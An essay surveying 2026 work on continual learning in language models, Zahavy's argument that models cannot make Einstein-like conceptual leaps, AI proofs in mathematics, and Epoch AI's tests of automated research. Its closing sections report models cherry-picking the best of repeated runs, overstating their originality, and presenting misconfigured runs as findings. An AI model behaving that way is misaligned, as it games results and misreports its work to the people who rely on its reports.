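Developers can also put new knowledge into the weights by retraining the model on a larger body of text. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) say in *Language Models Need Sleep* that this works but costs too much to do often. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, costs less, but repeated rounds often cause the model to lose earlier knowledge.

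Behrouz and colleagues compare today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new lasting memories. A transformer's attention layers handle the current context, and its other main layers hold knowledge that stopped changing when training ended, but nothing moves information from the context into that knowledge.

Their earlier work on "nested learning" filled the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different rates:

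y = MLP_k( … MLP₂(MLP₁(x)))

Each MLP is a block of weights. Block ℓ changes only once every C_ℓ steps, when it applies all the corrections that have accumulated since its last change:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ η g

where θ_ℓ stands for the block's weights, g for the correction at each step and η for the step size. Suppose three blocks update every 10, 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. A name that comes up once can affect the fast block and soon be overwritten. A rule that keeps coming up contributes to many of the corrections in the slow block's next update, so it is more likely to last. This postpones forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because the slow block still has to fit new knowledge into the same weights.

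### Sleep

Google's sleep framework adds a phase in which the model takes in little or no new input and reorganises what it has learned. Google Research presented this approach to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* (October 2026).

Sleep begins with consolidation, in which the model switches on some unused weights in a slower block, then copies knowledge into them from a faster one. The model without the new weights acts as a teacher, and the enlarged model is its student. The student receives only part of a text the teacher wrote and tries to continue it, earning a higher reward the closer it gets to the teacher's version. It also learns from the teacher's evaluation of text the student wrote. The older weights in the slow block don't change, and the model switches off a set of weights in the faster block. Switching on new weights while leaving the old ones unchanged resembles adding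 a third weight to the café network.

The next stage is dreaming, which in this method does change the model's weights. The model generates its own practice material, mostly about what it has recently learned, and trains on it by reinforcement learning. It sometimes combines parts of the network that normally handle unrelated subjects, which is meant to connect the knowledge they contain. People don't supervise this stage.

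Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped in tests of learning new facts, learning from a few examples, using long texts and continual learning. However, adding weights makes the network larger, and sleep itself takes computation. A student that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes, and practicing on dreams that no person has checked could reinforce those mistakes.

### A model that edits its own weights

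Sleep still relies on ordinary training methods. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked those methods and had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, change its weights by writing code. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems. It could then read and replace its weights, examine its activations and test an edited version against the original, with up to 20 runs of the model and 200 runs of code.

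The model's main problem was that it often failed to stop. In one session, 80.5% of its practice answers ran out of tokens, although 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its activations on 20 answers that had finished with those on 20 that hadn't, and found a direction u that separated them. It then weakened that direction slightly in an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

where W is a table of weights. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later series of eight sessions, the software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted three edits and gave up five times. Its best edit raised one setting by 0.5 throughout the linear-attention layers, and accuracy reached 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points.

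This result is remarkable, but it is far from learning a job. The edits seem mainly to have helped the model finish answers it could already work out, not to have taught it new facts. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, but each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three unrelated improvements would come in rising order by chance one time in six.

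In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight table with noise in a copy of the model, and the copy's accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in that table and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other tables, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%. Capping only the damaged table would have raised it to 55%, so capping the others made the copy less accurate. Fan and colleagues compare this to a broken robot that fixes itself, although the model that made the repair was not the damaged one.

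Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 9 billion added random noise to its weights and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

### Measuring improvement on the job

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a system learned anything along the way, because it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its experience of the earlier tasks and once without. They define the gain as

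gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where each r is an average score and r_max is the highest possible one. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and the column names are cryptic. The system scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so remembering these quirks helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

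These are some of the results from June 2026:

| Method | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Model's own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
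| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Model's own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. These results broadly support that, but one such system, Mem0, did as well as keeping the whole history with the same model at the same cost. The margins of error are also wide, up to 9 points for GPT-5.4, and the top two systems tie on the public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. In most fields, each series contained at most a few dozen tasks. Notes should be more useful over a year of work, when the whole history no longer fits in the model's context window.

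The systems often stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Sonnet with a notepad was the best at carrying knowledge into a changed environment, but it was slower to pick up what was new there. GPT-5.4 with its whole history picked up new information faster but carried over less of what it had learned before.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models in October 2026. It has 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and later levels draw on earlier work. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks. Failing a level ends the task, so failing the first level counts as failing all five. The same six models averaged 28% in one harness and 17% in another. The exam doesn't compare each system with a version that forgets, so its scores reflect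 both learning and general competence.

Results also depend on whether the tasks have anything in common. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, compared ordinary series of tasks with series designed so that solutions to earlier tasks would help with later ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists *AgentCL*'s subjects as coding, research and reasoning with language. On the designed series, memory systems differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge. On the ordinary series, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. A company whose work varies a lot should therefore expect less from an agent's memory than one that handles similar cases every day.

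### GPT-5's zero for long-term memory

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a much harsher result that people often cite. *A Definition of AGI* scored AI systems on the abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence. One of these is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three parts of it: remembering associations, remembering meaningful material and remembering things word for word (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025).

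The zero on Hendrycks's test fairly describes a network whose weights don't change, but it is less useful for describing a product that saves notes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists as unresolved whether such tests treat memory and tools comparably. The gains on Continual Learning Bench show that later systems can benefit from experience when the software preserves it, but they are measured on a different scale and can't be read as a new score on Hendrycks's test.

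### How many examples it takes

The number of examples a language model needs depends on where the learning takes place. In the context window, a model can learn about as quickly as a person, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. On the sales task in Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 improved by the third forecast.

Learning in the weights usually takes far more data. A robot's model may need hundreds of demonstrations of a task, while a person new to the robot can learn to operate it by remote control with very little practice. Patel takes this as evidence that what robotics lacks is a better learning method. A reader who commented on his essay guessed that models might need 1,000 times as much data as people.

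The same reader argued that this needn't hold AI back, because copies of a model can pool their experience. Suppose a person needs 50 examples to learn a skill and a model needs 50,000. If 10,000 copies share the work, each has to collect only five. This could work very well for common jobs such as bookkeeping. It wouldn't help with Patel's macrophages if only one laboratory prepares its slides that way. The reader also conceded that a model couldn't learn to win a war like this, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

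### Whether notes are enough

The reader also suggested that learning in context might become good enough to count as continual learning. With enough varied practice, a model could learn to take notes and work things out as it went along in a new situation. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* takes a similar view. It points out that an agent can keep what it learns in its weights, context window, memory files, harness or tools, and it treats the instruction files that coding agents already use as an early form of continual learning. On this view, major advances may not require a breakthrough.

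That argument is convincing for knowledge that people can write down, such as "Prices for electronics are in cents", which works as well in a file as in the weights. It is less convincing for recognising macrophages, since an expert who can recognise one may be unable to explain how. A system could save labelled pictures instead of a description, but it would have to look through them again for every new slide, while a change to the weights requires no extra computation each time the model uses it.

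Sutton thinks weights have to keep changing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations of the world. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but a demonstration on a leading language model would be better evidence than his confidence.

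Results from Continual Learning Bench can't settle the dispute yet, because Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that learn through context and notes. A direct test would compare a model that uses notes with one that is trained as it works, measuring how much each improves on the same tasks and what it forgets. Patel expected progress to be gradual. In December 2025, he predicted that a company would release something it called continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

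Even if changing the weights proves better for some skills, companies will have reasons to prefer notes for tasks where notes work. An employee can read, correct or delete a note, and the company can give its notes to the next model it buys. If it had changed the weights instead, it would have to repeat the training on the new model.

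## Forming new ideas

An agent that remembered every lesson from its job would still mostly learn things that somebody there already knew. A superintelligent system would also have to find explanations that nobody has thought of. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy argues that language models can't do this. He works at Google DeepMind and contributed to AlphaProof, so he doesn't underrate what the models can prove.

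Zahavy takes the terms deduction, induction and abduction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If this mushroom causes a fever and Ann ate one, she will get a fever. Induction works out the rule from many cases, such as twenty people who ate the mushroom and got a fever. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and guesses what would explain it. Ann has a fever, so perhaps she ate the mushroom, although she may have flu instead.

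Guessing that Ann ate a mushroom requires only a rule that people already know. Language models are good at this kind of abduction. Doctors use it to make diagnoses, and Microsoft's system diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly. Zahavy's definition of abduction also includes inventing a new rule. He grants that the ARC puzzles call for an abductive leap, because a few pairs of grids are too little for statistics and there are no instructions to deduce from. Six months after he wrote that, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. That leaves his claim that some leaps, like Einstein's, depend on physical experience.

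### A theory with almost no error to correct

Zahavy argues against the view that discovery is a form of data compression, which is closely related to the argument that predicting text requires modelling the world. His case study is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Newton's theory of gravity made hardly any prediction errors, so a system that improves only by reducing such errors would have had little to learn from.

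The one known exception was Mercury, whose elliptical orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so the discrepancy is roughly 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or one part in 12 million of a full circle. It was also easy to patch. Some astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, and in 1894 Asaph Hall removed the discrepancy by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. A system that chose theories only by how well they fit the data would have had little reason to prefer curved spacetime to Hall's change.

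This part of the argument is sound. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict orbits didn't even learn Newton's law of gravitation.

But Einstein did have an error to correct. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Both theories were in print, so a reader could find the contradiction without making any observations. Zahavy accepts that a language model might find it, much as it finds a bug in a program, but says that finding a contradiction is different from knowing how to fix it. The lack of error in the data is therefore a much greater obstacle to a system that learns only by predicting data than to a trained model asked to compare two theories.

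### The physicist in the lift

Einstein's fix began with what he called the happiest thought of his life, in 1907. Imagine a physicist in a closed lift that a rocket is pulling through empty space with acceleration a. When the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rushes up to meet them, so both seem to fall with acceleration a, whatever they are made of. On Earth, Newton's theory gives the acceleration of a falling object as

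a = (m_g / m_i) × g

where m_g is the mass that gravity pulls on, m_i is the mass that resists being accelerated, and g is the strength of gravity. Everything falls at the same rate only because m_g and m_i are equal. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it. Einstein's answer was that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which is now called the equivalence principle.

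Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have deduced this principle, because it was a new premise, or reached it by induction, because there was no large body of data pointing to it. He thinks Einstein found it by imagining what the physicist would feel and recognising the feeling of weight. Einstein also said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of this jump because they have never felt anything fall. He proposes an interactive world model, in which a system could cut the lift's cable and find out what happens. He doesn't think a video generator would be enough, because it shows what usually comes next without letting the system intervene.

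This is the weakest step in the argument, because working out what happens in the lift doesn't require senses. Newton's equations imply that every loose object will accelerate towards the floor at the same rate, and a language model can write a ten-line program that shows it. But the program can't identify this coincidence as the most important fact about gravity.

Bodily experience also gives out quickly. The equivalence principle implies that gravity bends light, since a beam crossing the lift would appear to curve. If the lift is 3 metres wide and accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, the beam drops by

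½ × 9.8 × (3 / (3 × 10⁸))² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

which is less than a third of the width of a proton. Einstein got that by reasoning. And a world model trained on recordings of everyday life would have learned a world in which light travels straight and clocks never slow down, so practice in it would leave Newton's theory looking as good as ever.

Einstein's account of how he thought is good evidence about his own thinking, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the same idea.

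### What Zahavy concedes

Zahavy thinks a current language model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations in 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. This mistake delayed them by two years. Zahavy suggests that a machine could find such a mistake by trying different subsets of the assumptions. He lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted the theory to meet, which have only 128 subsets.

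This concession is larger than it seems, because several of the seven requirements took no great leap. One is that the theory must agree with Newton's where Newton's works. Another is that the energy of a gravitational field itself produces gravity, which Einstein deduced from E = mc² and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, as Zahavy himself says. If a model could do everything except supply the equivalence principle and perhaps one or two other premises, it would be missing only a small part of eight years' work, though everything else depended on that part.

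Zahavy limits his proposal about simulated experience to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he says, the raw material may be formal systems instead, although someone still has to make the jump. Success in mathematics therefore can't refute his claim about the senses, but it can show that a language model is able to make the jump.

### The mathematics of 2026

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the disproof was the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and it was innovative because it drew on a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

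On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and patched 14 others, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take k values, and a list of constraints on pairs of variables. In each constraint, the value of one variable fixes the value of the other, as in x − y = 3 (mod k). If all the constraints can hold at once, the puzzle is easy: pick a value for one variable, follow the constraints to the others, and start again with a different value if that fails. If only 99% can hold, one bad constraint can throw off everything after it. Khot conjectured that for every small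 ε there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

- puzzles in which at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold at once
- puzzles in which at most a share ε can

Computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve NP-hard problems. The proof matters because it implies that the standard approximation methods are already the best possible for a large class of optimisation problems.

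Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published the text messages she sent him about OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a value, so that a checker can tell whether the whole is consistent by reading only a few bits. The "long code", which is standard in this field, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. If there are k = 10 possible values, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, answers. A noise test checks whether the answers to two slightly different questions agree. Moshkovitz said the model's code was neither the long code nor its shorter relative, and that it used some "crazy recursive construction".

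She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant, and she still suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code. These were first impressions, sent within hours. Still, she didn't recognise the construction, and few people were in a better position to spot a familiar one.

Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT had proved a related but weaker result, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, after Minzer had spent seven years on similar problems. They posted their 95-page manuscript within three days of hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. According to Huxiu, their proof also relied on a new construction of an error-correcting code. If their code counts as a new idea, the model's should too, unless there is a specific reason to treat it differently.

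Other results in the release also surprised specialists. One is a method of multiplying matrices in time that grows as n^(9/4), compared with the previous record of about n^2.37. Aaronson describes its approach as completely different from the previous one. The model also gave a positive answer to a question about building quantum operations that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Most of his field had expected a negative answer, so the model was not just repeating what experts believed.

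### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, for example, and the estimate is too high by about 130.

In August, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the distribution of primes along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.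 Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers.

Alpöge did a good deal of the thinking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting and then steered the work towards a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. This is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a language model working together, unlike the October manuscripts, which a model wrote.

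It's also hard to tell what the new ideas are. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that he was pretty sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers but gave up after it had passed 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, they can compare the two proofs.

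### New concepts, or search within the old axioms?

A sceptic can reply that all of this is deduction. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms mathematicians already use, so on this view the models have searched a very large space without adding anything to it.

Nearly every proof by a human also relies on existing axioms. Mathematicians rarely propose new axioms; they usually invent definitions. In the proof assistant Lean, a definition is an abbreviation. Anyone could replace it with the longer expression it stands for and the theorem would still follow, just as a recipe could describe an oven every time instead of using the word.

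Definitions matter because they shorten the search for a proof. Suppose a proof takes 60 steps, with ten options at each step. A blind search would have 10⁶⁰ possibilities to cover. The right five intermediate statements would split the proof into six stretches of ten steps, leaving only 6 × 10¹⁰ possibilities in total. Choosing those statements well is most of what people admire in a mathematician, and a new code that makes a hardness proof possible is the same kind of contribution. If the model's code doesn't count as a new idea because it came from "search within accepted axioms", then Minzer's code doesn't count either.

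Zahavy had already conceded deduction to machines in January, and even said that one might derive Einstein's equations, so he can't fairly be accused of changing his criterion. But a better distinction is between pursuing a goal that somebody else supplies, as in theorem proving, and choosing the goal. Einstein had no conjecture to prove and had to decide that gravity needed a new theory when the old one worked. People chose the Erdős problem, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and had been saying for decades that they were important. The August result on primes, which nobody had asked for, comes closest to being an exception. According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

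Critics would have to set the standard in advance to avoid changing it after each result. Tao's remark did this for the Riemann hypothesis, although he may turn out to be wrong about what the proof needs. Another standard is whether other people later use an idea for problems it was not designed for. That takes years to apply, but it works the same way for ideas from people and from machines, and it doesn't depend on how strange a construction looks at first. The unit-distance result has begun to meet this standard, since mathematicians understood it well enough to improve it.

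### Models that have not read the answer

Asking a current model to invent general relativity would be pointless because its training data includes textbooks on the subject. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it could derive the theory.

Einstein conceived the equivalence principle in 1907 and discussed it in print that year, so a model trained on physics up to 1911 could read about it. The model would still have to work through the long derivation, which Zahavy already thinks a machine could manage. Success would be an impressive feat of reasoning, but testing the jump would require training text that stops before 1907.

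Michael Hla has trained a model on text from before 1900, which predates both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Such text could include reports of the failed attempts to detect the ether and the precise tests of falling bodies.

The results of any experiment like this would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from that period than a modern training set contains, so a failure might only show that the model was weak. A success could come from later knowledge that leaked into the training data, such as a modern introduction in a scanned Victorian book, or from hints in the questions. Asking what a physicist in an accelerating lift would notice, for example, already supplies much of the idea. A convincing test would give the model all the physics of the time and ask what was wrong with it.

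### Noticing a change and explaining it

Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, avoid the problem of memory by inventing what the model has to explain. Their test, Elenchos, starts from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. The researchers may secretly change the system's rules, and the model has to decide whether they did and, if so, which rules would account for the system's behaviour.

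The function that turns x into x + x normally gives 3 + 3 when applied to 3, but in an altered system it might give 3 + x. It's easy to see that something is wrong, but harder to work out that the system now replaces only the first x, and harder still if a second altered rule sometimes hides the effect of the first.

The results, from July 2026, follow that pattern. Models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify how. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Longer reasoning seemed to help only modestly, a finding the researchers describe as preliminary.

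This is evidence of a weakness in abduction, but it doesn't support Zahavy's explanation, because nothing about the lambda calculus depends on having a body. The task is also closer to debugging than to inventing a concept. The tests came before GPT-6 Astra, which did extremely well at working out the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the results may not hold for the newest models.

### Inventing a method, and knowing what matters

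Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more direct test of invention, from the research group Epoch AI. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to devise a new way of training language models. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it after the two models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access.

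Neither model's method came close to the human one. Fable 5's brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied techniques already available to it. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look good, since the best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one. In their write-ups, both models overstated how original their methods were.

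GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as forming them. Both had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper, but neither matched its results.

Epoch has also tried models on its own staff's work, including planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

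Newer models did better but had similar faults. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

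The tasks came from one organisation, and its staff judged the results by their own standards. Even so, the results differ sharply from those in mathematics. In October a model could find a proof that specialists had sought for more than twenty years, but the best public models could not reliably tell an interesting result from a badly configured experiment. A proof checker rejects a bad idea at once, but no program can do the same for a research question that isn't worth asking, so this kind of judgement is much harder to train by reinforcement learning. The lift story also depends on this judgement more than on any feeling of falling, because other physicists knew that all objects fall at the same rate and didn't think it needed explaining.

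ARC-AGI-4, ARC Prize's planned test of invention, will need a way to score ideas that its designers haven't had. Epoch's training experiment did this by measuring how much a new method improved performance, whatever the method was. This works only when someone has already decided what counts as an improvement.
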